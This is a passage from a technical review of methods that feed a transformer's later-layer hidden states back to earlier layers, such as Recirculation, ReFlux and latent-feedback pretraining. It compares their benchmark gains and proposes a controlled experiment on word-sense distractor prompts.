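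Mozer and four co-authors followed this up with Recirculation, which returns deep states in a model without retraining it. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, describe it with an equation. If $\ell$ is the higher layer and $\ell^*$ the lower one, the new state of token *i* at the lower layer is

$$\tilde{h}_i^{\ell^*} = \beta\, h_i^{\ell^*} + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert h_i^{\ell^*} \rVert}{\lVert h_i^{\ell} \rVert}\, h_i^{\ell}$$

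The fraction rescales the deep state to the length of the shallow one. Back-patching replaces the shallow state completely, whereas here a typical setting keeps 90% of it ($\beta = 0.9$) and adds a small share of the deep state ($\alpha = 0.15$). (Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead describe Recirculation as taking the deep state from the preceding token.)

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the deep state still contains much of what the shallow one already has. Ye and colleagues therefore return only the difference between them:

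$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\ell} - h_i^{\ell^*}$$

On web text, returning the full deep state of Gemma3-4B lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.7 to 22.8. Returning the difference between the deep and shallow states lowered it to 21.9. Adding a copy of the shallow state raised perplexity slightly, so making a state stronger didn't help on its own.

The method, ReFlux, trains a small network called a router to choose which pairs of layers to connect and how strongly, while the language model stays fixed. In the synchronous version, the model processes the text once, then processes it again with each token's differences added. In the streaming version, each token receives the differences from the token before it, so one pass is enough. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged across three models.

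| Method | Computation per generated token | Gain on eight benchmarks | Gain on the two multi-hop benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculation | 2× | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Repeating a block of layers | 1.2–1.3× | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ReFlux, streaming | 1× | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| ReFlux, synchronous | 2× | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require the model to combine facts from different passages, so they test context integration more directly than Biran and colleagues' questions, which depend on facts learned in training.

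#### Extra computation or better access

The amount of computation doesn't explain the gains from ReFlux. Recirculation uses as much computation as synchronous ReFlux but achieves almost nothing on these benchmarks, while streaming ReFlux adds almost no computation. ReFlux has a trained router, which the other methods lack, but on two sets of science questions, returning full states through a trained router barely changed Gemma3-4B's scores. They were 83.1% and 55.9%, compared with 82.9% and 56.2% for the unmodified model. Returning differences along fixed routes raised the scores to 84.2% and 57.5%. The content returned seems to matter more than the choice of route, at least on those questions.

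However, the streaming results show that most of the multi-hop gain doesn't require a better representation of the question. On these benchmarks, the streaming version processed the prompt normally and began returning differences only when the model started to write. The passages, the question and the final prompt token therefore had the same hidden states as in the unmodified model. Since the final prompt token determines the first token of the reply, the 4.0-point gain must have arisen after that first token. The synchronous version does change the hidden states of the question, but it gained only 0.7 points more.

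Ye and colleagues distinguish between results that a model hasn't computed yet and results that it has computed but can't access where it needs them. They argue that written reasoning addresses the first problem and ReFlux the second. With Qwen3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, ReFlux raised accuracy from 44.5% to 49.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 44.7% and made the replies more than three times as long. On school arithmetic, reasoning raised accuracy from 88.6% to 91.8%, while ReFlux raised it to 90.4%.

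The failure of written reasoning on the multi-hop questions is more evidence that the model doesn't fail them for lack of computation. But it also fits poorly with the view that the model has the bridge and can't access it in time, because writing the bridge down should have solved that problem too. Biran and colleagues expected written reasoning to work far better than back-patching on such questions. Perhaps Qwen3-8B often wrote down the wrong bridge, in which case ReFlux may have helped it find the right one.

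The perplexity results are harder to connect with the use of context. The relative benefit of returning states shrank as the text grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens, although one might expect it to grow if returned states mainly helped a model integrate what it had read. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having less room to improve. Perplexity fell most in Gemma3-12B, from an average of 32.8 to 22.5. The starting score of 32.8 is suspicious because the much smaller Gemma3-4B scored 17.2 on the same texts without modification, and a larger model from the same family should normally do better. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting a problem specific to that setup.

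Returning a state to an earlier layer can also do harm by putting the model in a condition that never occurs in training. Earlier work found no clear benefit from Recirculation in Qwen models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to additions that changed the length of the state vector, and they found consistent gains after restoring the original length. A null result may therefore reflect how the researchers inserted the states, and doesn't show that the information was already available at the layers that use it.

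### Training a model to use its own later states

ReFlux adds a path to a model that has already been trained, whereas a model trained with such a path can learn what to send through it. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) give the model each new token together with the model's previous prediction, as probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens. During training, another language model supplies these predictions in advance, so the model being trained can still process all positions at once.

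The first experiment tested whether two-layer models could follow a series of rearrangements of five objects, as in a shell game. An ordinary transformer could follow only six steps and did no better than guessing from 12 steps on, even with eight times the usual training. With feedback learned from a recurrent model, a model of the same depth reached 96% accuracy at 32 steps, twice the longest series in its training. The feedback lets the chain of computation grow with the text, so this gain does come from extra sequential steps. The result shows that returning later states to earlier layers can make up for having too few layers, but the experiment doesn't test for late integration.

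In ordinary language models, feedback helped less with equal training computation than with equal training text. With 1 billion parameters and the same amount of training text, the feedback model scored 35.0% on tasks that require a written answer, and the standard model scored 32.9%. With the same amount of training computation, the standard model could train on 42% more text and scored 34.8%. The feedback model's lead on multiple-choice questions fell from 2.0 points to 0.9. Two other feedback designs fell behind the standard transformer on everything except arithmetic once training computation was equal.

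This model also returns limited information to earlier layers. The riverside sense of "bank" could reach them only to the extent that it changed the predicted next words. Xiong and colleagues' design, Attention Latent Feedback, returns richer information by letting each attention or MLP sublayer read the previous token's outputs from its own depth and every greater depth. It adds about 1.1% to the computation needed to generate text. In a model with 4 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%.

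The final quarter of training used two passes over the text, which would add roughly 25% to the computation if both passes took the same amount. In a smaller model, the method matched standard training with 38% more text. The extra computation therefore probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

Most of the benefit came from nearby depths. When each sublayer could read only its own depth and the next three sublayers, a span of about two layers, 89 to 94% of the improvement in predicting text remained. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable benefit from an even smaller change, letting later tokens read a layer's output instead of its input. This improved a 12-layer model's average prediction loss from 2.896 to 2.867 nats. Such small changes in depth can add up over a long text, since each token's improved state feeds into the next.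 But these gains are averages over all kinds of text, and they don't indicate that models often need to return a word's resolved meaning to a layer ten or twenty layers earlier.

### The missing experiment

None of these feedback models has a published result on distractor prompts like those of Lepori and colleagues. The closest test is in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which adds each token's top-layer state to the next token's input. Its prompts stated a fact with two possible values, followed by varying amounts of irrelevant text. Without feedback, a linear probe on the final token could identify the value only after several layers. With one step of feedback, the probe could identify it almost perfectly at layer 0, however long the irrelevant text was.

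The test shows that the previous token's top-layer state contained the fact and that the feedback delivered it to the bottom of the model. Delivery is almost guaranteed, because the design puts that state directly into the input. The test measures whether the fact can be read from the model's states, so it doesn't show that an answer would improve.

A direct test would add synchronous ReFlux to Gemma-2-9B and evaluate it on Lepori and colleagues' question pairs about word senses. It would compare ReFlux with frozen back-patching, with the layers chosen on some words and tested on others. It would also compare ReFlux with a control that uses the same amount of computation without returning deep states, for example by adding a copy of each token's shallow state before the second pass. A model that repeats a shared block of layers, like those in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), could be a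 third comparison, but it would need its own training.

The researchers could then restrict the feedback to one token at a time. If "bank" acquires its sense too late, returning states at "bank" alone should repair answers, mostly on the same questions that frozen back-patching repairs. If the model has the cue but doesn't use it, or something outweighs it, feedback at the final token should produce most of the repairs, and feedback at "bank" should add little. Measuring the log-odds gap with and without the cue would show whether the feedback strengthens the effect of "fishing" or just moves every answer towards "no".

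The comparison could include the streaming version if it returned differences throughout the prompt, not only during the reply. This would be slow because the model has to process the prompt one token at a time. In Ye and colleagues' measurements, prompts of about 1,100 tokens took 35 seconds instead of 0.07. The distractor prompts are much shorter, so the delay would be manageable.

A final check would use prompts that mention the bank before the fishing trip. Returning the states of "bank" to earlier layers shouldn't improve answers to these prompts. If it did, we couldn't attribute the improvement on the other prompts to earlier access to the cue.
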